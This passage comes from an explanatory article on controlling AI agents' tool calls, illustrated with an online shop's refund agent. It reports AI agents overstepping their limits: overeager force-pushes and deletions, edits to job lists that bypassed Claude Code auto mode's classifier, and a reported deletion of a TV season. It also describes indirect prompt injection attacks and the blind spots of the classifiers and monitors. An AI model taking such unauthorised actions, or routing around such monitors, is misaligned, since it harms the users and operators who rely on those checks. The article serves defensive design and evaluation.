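If no such pair exists, the rules meet the requirement in every situation the records can describe. Otherwise, someone has to revise the rules.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. They used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the less predictable AgentDyn. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted and refined the rules over ten rounds using half of the attack cases, and people reviewed the result. The researchers then tested the rules on the other half, with four models running the agent. ActGov reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 3–7% to zero on AgentDojo and from 4–11% to at most 0.7% on AgentDyn.

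Most attacks failed even without a defence, so the gain is only a few percentage points. The language model also remains a weak spot, because if it misjudges where an address came from, even sound rules will produce the wrong verdict.

### Permissions that run out

When a policy sets quotas, an agent can use up a permission it needs later. Agenra is a policy language designed for this problem. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote its core in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked mathematical proofs.

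The main example is an agent that must send Alice the public part of a confidential report once. The policy requires the text to come from a particular filtering step and the address from a designated directory. The user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application must each have at least one send left. Agenra deducts the send before the mail program runs and doesn't restore it if the attempt fails, so a retry can't send the report twice.

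Widening an entry in such a policy can block calls that the policy used to allow. Suppose an agent has to delete records A and B, and the policy allows one deletion of B and, listed second, one deletion of A. A developer then widens the entry for B to cover either record. If the agent deletes A first, Agenra counts this against the first entry that fits, which is now the widened one. Only the entry for A is left, so the agent's call to delete B fails. The change also lets the agent delete A twice, which nobody intended.

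Agenra can check a policy revision before deployment by trying to prove that every sequence of calls that worked under the old policy still works under the new one. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this check on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. It approved all 21 that kept every workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. Because the revisions were invented, the perfect score is weak evidence about changes in real companies. A revision can also pass the check and still be unsafe. For example, raising the report agent's limit from one email to two keeps everything that worked before, but it also lets the agent send the report twice.

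Trials with live agents gave less support for the system. Under attack, an unguarded Qwen model sent out the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and an unguarded Hermes model did so in 1 of 20. Neither model did so with Agenra, but a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand worked just as well. The case for Agenra therefore depends more on catching bad revisions than on stopping attacks. Its proofs assume that calls run one at a time, and they don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and forwards the calls.

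### What a proof covers

LeanGuard also uses Lean, to prove that the enforcement point follows its rules. A policy contains permits, which make a call eligible, requirements, which add conditions, and forbids, which rule a call out. Sankar and colleagues define the decision as follows:

allow the call if and only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no rule runs into an error.

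Because of the last condition, missing or malformed data leads to a refusal. The researchers also defined the rules separately in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about the order of events. They then proved that, for every possible history, the program allows a call exactly when this definition allows it. Lean checks the proof when somebody builds the policy, so the agent doesn't wait for a proof on each call.

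To test LeanGuard on τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules covering the benchmark's shop, airline and telecoms tasks, and ran five Qwen models of different sizes on 278 tasks each. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and with it they carried out none. The researchers acknowledge that this zero follows from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls its rules allow. As a more independent measure, a language model compared the agents' actions with the full written policy. It flagged violations in 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it, though this judge was one of the models under test and made some mistakes.

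LeanGuard was also tested on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. It reduced the success rate of direct attacks, in which the malicious request comes from the user, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%.

When LeanGuard refuses a call, it can also try small changes to the arguments, and it returns a changed call only if Lean can prove that the policy allows it. Of 1,613 refusals on τ²-bench, 252 came from argument values, and the search found a repair for 88 of these, in a median time of two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88 cases, the repair was to send a refund to the original payment method. The search ran on recorded refusals after the tests, so it didn't show how agents would use the repairs. A repaired call may also follow every rule without being what the customer wanted. The rule-writer has to specify which changes are acceptable.

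The proof only rules out errors where the program's decisions differ from its rules. It can't show that the rules are the right ones, that the facts are true, or that every call goes through the check. In the shop, a proof could show that no refund above 100 euros is issued, but one customer could still collect ten refunds of 99 euros. ActGov's check goes somewhat further because it compares the rules with separate safety requirements, but somebody has to think of those requirements too.

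### How to recognise a failing policy

When a rule is missing, the log looks normal because every call has a valid permission and nothing produces an error. Sankar and colleagues found such gaps by reviewing 88 runs that their judge had flagged. Some flags were false alarms, but others pointed to parts of the written policy that nobody had turned into rules, such as a limit on the total mobile data an agent may add to an account.

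Shivakumar and colleagues found a gap in their own report policy. It required the email's text to come from the filter but didn't restrict the filter's input, so an attacker's text could pass through and reach Alice. An additional rule about the input closed the gap. In both cases, finding the problem depended on comparing the agent's behaviour with what the company wanted, not just with the policy.

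If an agent bypasses the enforcement point, a change appears in an outside system without a matching decision in the log. The shop could check for this every night by comparing the payment company's list of refunds with the refunds the policy allowed.

The agent's replies are another such route. In 289 of the DTap runs, an attack succeeded even though LeanGuard had not allowed any call that changed anything. The harm was in the text of the replies, such as a false statement about company policy or a misreported bill. In the shop, the agent sends its messages through the email tool, but a rule that checks only the recipient won't stop an email promising a refund of 500 euros.

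False facts are harder to spot, because the log contains the right rule and a verdict that follows from it. In LeanGuard's τ²-bench tests, a language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm a change. It sometimes recorded the confirmation incorrectly, for example by leaving out a limit on what the customer was willing to pay. The enforcement point should log the facts behind each verdict so somebody can check them against their source.

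### Permissions that go stale

A permission can be right when the enforcement point grants it but wrong by the time the action happens, because a relevant fact has changed in between. Muro's *After ‘Allow’* describes an agent that prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier. The payment passes every check. Three minutes later the company puts the supplier under fraud review, and two minutes after that the payment comes up for execution.

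Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, which long predates AI agents. *Mind the Gap* (2025) argues that the standard defences fit agents poorly because they rely on a fixed sequence of steps, while an agent makes a new plan for each prompt and reasons between tool calls.

Some changes don't matter, and the payment can still go ahead if, for example, the supplier moves its headquarters. Muro therefore recommends deciding in advance which facts must still be true when the action runs, and what should happen if the system can't check them, for instance because the fraud service is down.

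A permission can also become outdated almost immediately if two agents act at the same time. In an example from Peng, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two agents each try to spend one more. Both calls are checked before either credit is counted, so both go through and the team ends the day at 11. The cumulative rule for refunds has the same weakness. Suppose a customer who has already received 99 euros complains about two more lamps in two conversations at once. Both checks use the total of 99 euros and allow another 99-euro refund, so the customer ends up with 297 euros despite the limit of 200.

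The crudest remedy is to finish each call's check and action before starting the next call's check. Peng points out that unrelated calls then wait for each other, and that one pending approval can block them all. Peng's system, MasuGate, protects only the state that the rule depends on, which for the shop would be this customer's refund total.

When another company handles the payment, the shop usually can't combine the check and the payment in one step, but it can reserve the amount first. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes a simple check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which records the maximum use before the call and corrects it afterwards. If nobody can tell whether the call went through, the maximum normally stays counted as used. In the shop, one conversation would raise the customer's total to 198 euros before contacting the payment company, leaving too little for the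 other conversation. A failed payment might block a customer's allowance until somebody sorts it out, but that is a smaller problem than paying too much.

Outdated approvals may be a less common fault than approvals that never covered the agent's action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products have fixed. In five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did.

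The remedy for both is to check authority in the same step as the write, and to require a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose that on Monday someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. On Tuesday the ticket has reached version 8, and someone approves the change for that version but then withdraws the approval. If each condition were checked separately, the change would pass, because Monday's approval is still in force and Tuesday's names the current version, even though no approval for version 8 is in force.

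Telling the model that an approval has been withdrawn helps, but not reliably. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five models usually went ahead, even when a lookup would have revealed the change. In a set of coding tasks where the agents' permission to publish to production was withdrawn, a check that looked only at the software let all twelve attempts through, while a check of the agents' authority at the moment of the write stopped them all. In eleven cases the agents then published to a staging site, which they had separate permission to do.

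### Do strict rules block useful work?

A shop owner might worry that these rules will stop the agent from doing its job. ActGov, LeanGuard and LedgerAgent measured how many tasks agents completed with and without the rules. The figures below leave out attacks, and those given as a range cover several models.

| System | Tasks | Completed without rules | Completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | Customer service (τ²-bench) | 72.7% | 70.9% |
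| LeanGuard | DTap, with no permission to change anything | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, with rules developed on AgentDyn | 46.7–76.7% | 43.3–66.7% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, with rules developed on AgentDojo | 76.7% | 10.0% |
| LedgerAgent | Online shop | 33.6–61.0% | 58.1–70.6% |
| LedgerAgent | Telecoms | 80.3–90.8% | 74.8–76.5% |

Both very large losses occurred because the rules didn't provide for the work the agents had to do. On DTap, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read but not change anything, so tasks such as booking a trip were bound to fail. About half of the lost cases were medical tasks in which LeanGuard refused to register the patient. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required a change, completion stayed at 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. ActGov fell to 10% when Zhang and colleagues applied rules from one benchmark to the unfamiliar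 tasks of another.

A team can find most such problems before customers do by running the policy on recordings of ordinary cases and checking what it would have blocked. The refund agent's policy should pass this test before it goes live, and again whenever the shop adds a tool or a new kind of case.

Even a policy made for the job can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. With LeanGuard, completion of the shop tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, a larger drop than its average for customer service. Part of this drop may come from a rule that let agents modify each order only once, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls. If the refund agent's completion rate fell as much, staff would have to handle about 79 more cases a day.

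It helps to tell the agent why a call was blocked. When LeanGuard named the broken rule and added a hint, it blocked 719 calls, compared with 983 when it gave no reason. Agents given the explanation also more often met the missing condition and went on to complete the action. Overall completion was 70.9% with the explanation and 68.9% without it, a difference that could be chance.

Uddin and colleagues found that agents completed more shop tasks with checks in place, but all three models did worse in telecoms. Nearly all the remaining failures in telecoms came from steps the agent left out, which checks can't supply because they only stop wrong calls.

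These percentages count every uncompleted task equally. If a refund is wrongly refused, the customer waits until an employee looks at the case, but if one is wrongly issued, the shop may not recover the money. That justifies strict rules on refunds even if they leave some tasks uncompleted. The shop has less reason for strict rules on address edits, which are easier to reverse.

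## Deciding which actions wait for approval, and whose

The shop's cumulative rule holds a customer's third refund for approval, and the shop must choose who or what decides. It can ask the user who gave the agent its task, or a second person who had no part in the task. It can use a classifier, here a language model that judges proposed actions. Or it can automatically refuse every action the policy holds.

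The user usually knows best what the task was. If a programmer's agent wants to delete a file in the programmer's own project, asking the programmer works well because the result also affects them. In the shop, the user is the customer, who can confirm a new delivery address but shouldn't approve their own refund.

Users also have to understand what they are approving. Anthropic explains in *How we contain Claude across products* that Claude Code, its agent for programmers, could start out by asking users for approval because most of them can read a command and judge its risk. Many users of Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work, can't, so Anthropic limits what Cowork can reach instead of relying on them to judge commands.

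A second person may know more and has less reason to approve an action without scrutiny, but the agent has to wait for the answer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype that kept such waits rare, built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person through Slack.

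Automatically denying actions that need approval suits an agent that runs when nobody is there to answer. Claude Code's dontAsk mode denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user, but the agent can still finish the parts of its task that need no approval.

### What the approver needs to see

At PocketOS, an approver who saw only the text of the agent's command could hardly have known that it would delete production data. A usable request names the object in words the approver recognises and describes the effect. It also shows who receives the money, message or data, and whether anyone can undo the action. For the customer's third refund, it might contain the following:

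| Field | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| Object | One lamp, 99 euros, delivered on Monday |
| Effect | Pays out 99 euros and brings this customer's refunds to 297 euros in 30 days, against a limit of 200 |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the lamp |
| Can it be undone? | No, the shop can only ask the customer to pay the money back |

The shop's software should fill in these fields from its own records. If the agent wrote the description, the misunderstanding behind a wrong call would probably appear there too. The approver also needs the customer's original complaint, since no record can show whether the lamp was broken.

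The effect is harder to show when the agent uses a general tool such as a shell. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes "make clean && make", a common command for deleting old build files and rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the build files, while in another it also removes the source code and its history, so an approver who reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

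Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated container and gives a model a short report of what happened. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request sets off a tool that destroys a file, each paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command. Without the report, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless commands and 84.3% of the harmful ones. When the model had to predict the effects from the project's files instead, it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands.

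Nobody can rehearse a payment or an email this way, because the money or the message leaves the container. But the shop's five tools are narrow enough that a call's arguments and the shop's records show most of what the call will do.

### Approval fatigue

Even a well-written request doesn't help if the approver has stopped reading. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

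A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some of them surely want a different design and aren't worried about safety, so the two figures measure different things. Still, the figures suggest that people pay more attention to one decision about the whole task than to dozens about single steps.

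Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 professional testers hired by a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while auto mode, Claude Code's classifier system, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

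In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six cases the tester blocked a command that auto mode allowed. It follows that 110 commands got past both. Adding these testers as a second check behind auto mode would have stopped only six more commands.

The testers also did worse as they saw more prompts, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Sending people fewer requests would probably help, but it wouldn't be enough to make them review carefully.

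The study is limited evidence for several reasons. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake had no consequences for them, though they may have taken more care because they knew somebody was evaluating them. The commands were clearly dangerous, while hard cases are often ambiguous. Anthropic, which sells the winning product, doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers answered prompts in the middle of other work, so the study is weak evidence about how an expert who looks at five requests a day would do.

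Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the business software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends manual approval for such high-stakes changes.

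### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed on 12 November that it was now the default on every plan. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

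Auto mode applies the user's fixed rules first. It then lets most read-only actions and most file edits inside the project proceed without review, because programmers can check edits in their version history. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive what the tools returned, so if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

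The decision has two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block the action when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The second stage is meant to correct false alarms, and most actions never reach it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent continues working.

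A team can also set rules for some actions instead of leaving them to the classifier. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes "ask" rules, which always prompt a person, and "deny" rules, which neither the classifier nor the user's instructions can override. Evan Magnussen at the health company Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails.

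OpenAI also uses a separate agent to review some actions by Codex, its coding agent (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The reviewer handles only requests to leave the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because Codex's limits stay the same and only the approver changes. Cursor has added a classifier agent too, and also gives prompt fatigue as the reason.

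Anthropic tested auto mode on two sets of real actions. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

### How far an approval reaches

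In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. One user had written "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites history shared with other programmers. In other cases it treated approval of an earlier action as approval of a similar one.

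An approval should cover one action because the approver has judged only one. An employee who approves the third 99-euro refund after looking at a photo of the broken lamp has not checked whether a fourth would be justified. If the approval covered all refunds to this customer, the cumulative rule would never again hold one for approval.

Claude Code now requires precise approvals. According to Anthropic's documentation, the message "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block on force-pushing, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers a single destructive action unless the user makes it a standing one. If a delete command gives its target only as a variable, a placeholder that the computer fills in later, Claude Code blocks it until the user names the exact path or the agent writes it into the command. Claude Code can also deny a call that other software changes after the review.

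Approvals also need a time limit, because the facts behind them change, as they did for the supplier that came under fraud review minutes after its payment passed every check. The shop might let an approval lapse after 24 hours, or as soon as the amount, the order or the receiving card changes. If nobody answers a request in that time, the shop should treat it as refused.

People who face too many approval requests tend to grant broad, permanent permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips nearly all checks. Such permissions let dangerous calls through along with the routine ones that annoyed the user. Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules when auto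 mode is on.

Prohibitions can safely last longer than approvals. If a user writes "don't push", Claude Code's auto mode blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban in a later message. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the ban can disappear with the message that contained it. A fixed rule is safer for actions that must never happen.

### A harder test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Their 128 prompts covered four kinds of work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts differed in how explicit they were, how many objects they might cover, and whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one.

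In one prompt, the user remarks that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The simulated system also contains jobs with similar names that belong to other people or other tickets. Ji and colleagues used a fixed rule, based on the ticket, the owner and the part of the system, to decide which jobs the user had authorised the agent to touch.

The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes. Of these, 142 affected something the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them (81.0%) through. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes (19.8%). Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks.

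The miss rate is high partly because 51 of the 115 missed changes never reached the classifier. The simulated systems' lists of jobs and stored files were inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited these lists directly, and auto mode doesn't review ordinary edits in the project. The classifier also did badly on the 160 changes it reviewed, missing 64 of 91 unauthorised changes (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%).

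Auto mode was stricter when the stakes were higher, but not much more accurate. When the prompts involved live systems instead of test systems, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of authorised changes it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing, which would return the decision to the person who knows what the request meant.

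The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different cases. Anthropic took its 52 actions from real sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues designed their cases so that the right and wrong targets would be easy to confuse. Anthropic's harmless cases were 10,000 calls from everyday work, while Ji and colleagues used 111 authorised changes from deliberately unclear situations.

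The harder test may seem artificial, but it covers kinds of action that Anthropic says auto mode should block. Anthropic's examples include an agent that deletes remote branches after a user asks it to "clean up old branches", and one that guesses which job a user means by "cancel my job". In the tests by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorised changes to branches and 17 of 32 to jobs.

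Ji and colleagues' results may be inaccurate because they used another Claude model to label the changes and ran each prompt only once. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The tests ran in April 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced the default classifier model and given it more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, so auto mode may now do better or worse.

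Giving a classifier more information about an action's effects seems to help considerably. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on 682 coding tasks with a risk of harm, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of Anthropic's model, and harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks. When they replaced auto mode's review with Caper's and kept the same agent and reviewing model, the rate fell to 10.0%. On the 102 tasks with destructive tools, the rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

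### What the error rates mean for 10,000 calls

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls a day, ten of them harmful. At Anthropic's rates for the full system, auto mode would let through 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 harmful calls a day and block 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless ones. The table repeats this calculation with the other rates, including those Anthropic measured for the first stage alone (6.6% missed and 8.5% wrongly blocked).

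| Error rates used | Harmful calls missed per day | Harmless calls blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test sets, first stage alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Anthropic's test sets, both stages | 1.7 | 40 |
| Stress test, all changes | 8.1 | 1,980 |
| Stress test, only changes the classifier reviewed | 7.0 | 3,185 |

The first two rows can be compared fairly because both come from the same test sets. Each day, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more harmful call. That is probably a good trade for a programmer whose work is in version control, but one more deleted production database a day would be a disaster.

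Even with the second stage, about 40 of the 48 blocked calls would be harmless, because harmful calls are rare. If the company sent every blocked call to a person, that person would mostly see false alarms and might soon start approving calls out of habit. Auto mode avoids this by reporting the block to the agent, which usually finds another way.

The last two rows don't predict results in everyday work, because the stress test's rate of false blocks comes from unclear requests and most everyday calls don't involve those. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained a block. If auto mode blocked a fifth of all harmless calls, almost every long session would contain one.

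Anthropic's figures have the opposite problem. If half of the ten harmful calls came from requests as vague as those in the stress test, auto mode would miss roughly 5 × 0.17 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.9 a day instead of 1.7. It missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, 17% of Anthropic's overeager actions and 81% of the unauthorised changes in the stress test. These rates depend at least as much on the cases as on the classifier. To measure its own rate, a company has to label a sample of its own agents' calls and count the misses.

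### Approvals for the refund agent

The shop has to start from how many decisions its staff can make properly. Suppose 600 of its 1,000 daily cases end in a refund, and each refund takes two minutes to review carefully. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours a day, and staff would soon be approving refunds without checking them. If the policy holds only 20 refunds a day for approval, reviewing them carefully takes 40 minutes.

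The shop could then divide the held actions as follows:

| Held action | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A refund that takes a customer over the limit | A support employee | The customer gains from a yes, and an employee can ask for photos of the damage |
| An address edit that doesn't match the customer's message | The customer, on the shop's website | Only the customer knows where the parcel should go |
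| An email that mentions money | A classifier | There are too many for staff to read |
| Closing one account | An employee who handles fraud | The customer loses access at once and their data after 30 days |
| Closing several accounts together | Nobody, because the shop refuses | The agent could repeat the mistake with the 400 customers of the parcel locker |

In the email row, only doubtful emails go to an employee, even though nobody can take back an email once the agent has sent it. Most of the agent's emails are harmless, and staff who had to approve hundreds a day would probably catch very little. The classifier can compare the amount in the email with the refund the shop actually issued, and it passes the email to an employee when the two differ.

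The shop can also use the tester study's method to check whether its staff still read the requests. Every few weeks, the software could insert a fake, clearly wrong request, such as a refund of 900 euros for a 40-euro lamp. If an employee approves it, the software pays nothing out, and the shop learns that it is sending that person too many requests or explaining them badly.

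## Carrying out actions so that they can be undone

Some wrong actions will get past both the policy and the approver. Whether anyone can repair the damage then depends on how the software carries out the action. Deleting a volume is irreversible if the server wipes the disk at once, but reversible for two days if the server waits that long. The agent makes the same call in both cases, so a team can often improve an action's grade without changing the agent.

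Researchers have written little about making agents' actions reversible. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, and found any rollback mechanism in only 27. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The count is an estimate from a selected set of works, but the selection should have favoured rollback because the review included searches specifically for it.

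### Previews

A preview shows what an action would change before the action is carried out. Railway's dashboard gives users this preview as a list of staged changes. Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run software on many machines, offers a preview, called a dry run, for some of its commands. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair failing cloud systems. These agents are instructed to try a command as a dry run wherever possible, so that a command with a mistake fails harmlessly.

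A preview requires one extra request and time for somebody to read the result. Many tools don't offer previews, and a preview can't undo an action. Like a permission, it can also go out of date before the real action runs.

### Delayed deletion at Railway

Delayed deletion puts a waiting period between the request to delete something and the deletion itself. At Railway the wait is 48 hours. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains what happens when a dashboard user deletes a volume:

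1. The server checks that the user has access to the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if the account has it.
2. The server starts a process in Temporal, a program for long-running jobs. Temporal keeps a history of every step, so the wait continues even if a server restarts in the meantime.
3. The process writes the planned deletion time into the volume's database record and emails the administrators.
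4. It waits until somebody cancels or the 48 hours run out.
5. If somebody cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise a second process detaches the volume from the services that use it, destroys the data on the disk and cleans up the records.

If an error interrupts the wait, the process clears the deletion time and reports the failure, so the volume survives. Another part of the code has a riskier default, deleting the volume immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay or is missing either the user or the identifier of the staged change. It would be safer to delay every deletion unless someone with the right permission explicitly asks to skip the wait.

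After the PocketOS incident in April 2026, Railway began delaying deletions made through the API as well, Abdelwahab reports. It now also delays the deletion of backups, so they no longer seem to be deleted together with the volume.

Delaying deletion by two days means paying for two more days of storage. It also keeps data that somebody wants gone quickly, such as a leaked password or a former customer's records. The delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, the wait ends on Sunday evening, when the email to the administrators may still be unread.

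The agent must not be able to end the delay before a deletion. Railway's process accepts messages that cancel the deletion or override the delay, so an agent that could send an override could delete immediately.

A team can make deletions of its own files reversible by moving the files rather than erasing them. When an agent in STRATUS tries to delete a file, its tool moves the file to a backup volume. This gets the file out of the agent's way, and a person can still restore it.

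### Snapshots, and a backup that failed

Delayed deletion doesn't help when an agent overwrites something. Undoing an overwrite requires a snapshot, a copy of the state from before the action. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes that the software around the agent take one automatically before each destructive action, so it can roll back if a later check fails. Larger snapshots take more storage and time.

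Restoring a snapshot can also remove correct work. Suppose the shop copies its database at 9:00, the agent saves a wrong address at 9:05, and a colleague notices at noon. Restoring the whole database would fix the address but lose three hours of orders. *DART* (2026) studies this problem in agents that must redo one failed step while keeping later work. It concludes that the system needs both saved copies and a rule for deciding which rollbacks are safe.

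To make the address change reversible, the shop can keep the old address next to the new one and restore it only if the current address is still the one the agent wrote. If the customer has since corrected it, restoring the old address would add a second mistake.

A backup is useful only if someone can restore it. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had lost a finished season of the reality show The Challenge, weeks before its premiere on 22 November. Aftonbladet's sources said that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

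The broadcaster, TV4, disputes the agent's part in this. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 at first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said that no agent had acted independently, and later the same day TV4 blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* points out, so outsiders will find its account hard to judge.

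TV4 named the failed backup as the main problem. The raw footage survived, but the editing was lost, and one of Aftonbladet's sources put the loss at several hundred days of work. TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. With a working backup, the delay would have been short, whoever or whatever deleted the files.

To find out whether a backup works, a team should restore it to a separate machine, open the files and note how long the restore took. It should do this before giving an agent permission to delete or overwrite anything, and repeat it regularly. It should also keep at least one copy that the agent has no credentials to access.

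### A refund request that times out

A snapshot of the shop's database doesn't help with a payment, because the money moves at another company. There the main risk is often that the agent does the right thing twice. Take the customer whose 40-euro lamp arrived broken:

1. The agent calls the refund tool, and the enforcement point sends the request to the payment company.
2. The payment company pays 40 euros to the customer's card and sends a confirmation.
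3. The connection drops and the confirmation never arrives. After 30 seconds, the agent receives the message "timed out".
4. The agent can't tell what happened. It would have received the same message if the request had got lost on the way to the payment company.
5. The agent sends the refund again.

An idempotency key makes the fifth step safe. It is a unique label on a request that lets the receiving service ignore repeats. The payment company saves the label with the result of the first request, and if the same label arrives again, it sends back the saved result without paying anything. The payment company's ledger would then look like this:

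| Event | Paid without a key | Total without a key | Paid with a key | Total with a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request arrives | 40 euros | 40 euros | 40 euros | 40 euros |
| Confirmation gets lost | 0 | 40 euros | 0 | 40 euros |
| Second request arrives | 40 euros | **80 euros** | 0 | **40 euros** |

If the first request had never arrived, the second would have paid the 40 euros. With a key, the total is 40 either way, so the agent doesn't need to find out which message got lost. Without a key, the shop's cumulative rule wouldn't have caught the double payment, since 80 euros is well within the limit of 200.

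The shop has to choose the key carefully. If the software makes up a new key for each attempt, the payment company treats a retry as a separate refund and pays both. But if the key depends only on the order and the amount, a customer who bought two lamps that both arrived broken would get only one refund of 40 euros. The payment company would treat the second request as a repeat, pay nothing and send back the first confirmation, so the agent would tell the customer that the money was on its way.

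A better key, such as "order 5512, second lamp, refund", identifies what the shop is refunding. The software should save the key before it sends the request, so that a restart can't produce a different one.

### How often agents do things twice

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents recover when a service makes a change but its confirmation gets lost. It ran twelve tasks, including a subscription renewal and a wire transfer, with and without this fault. When two small open models ran with software that repeated a call after any error, 53% of the trials with the fault produced a duplicate change.

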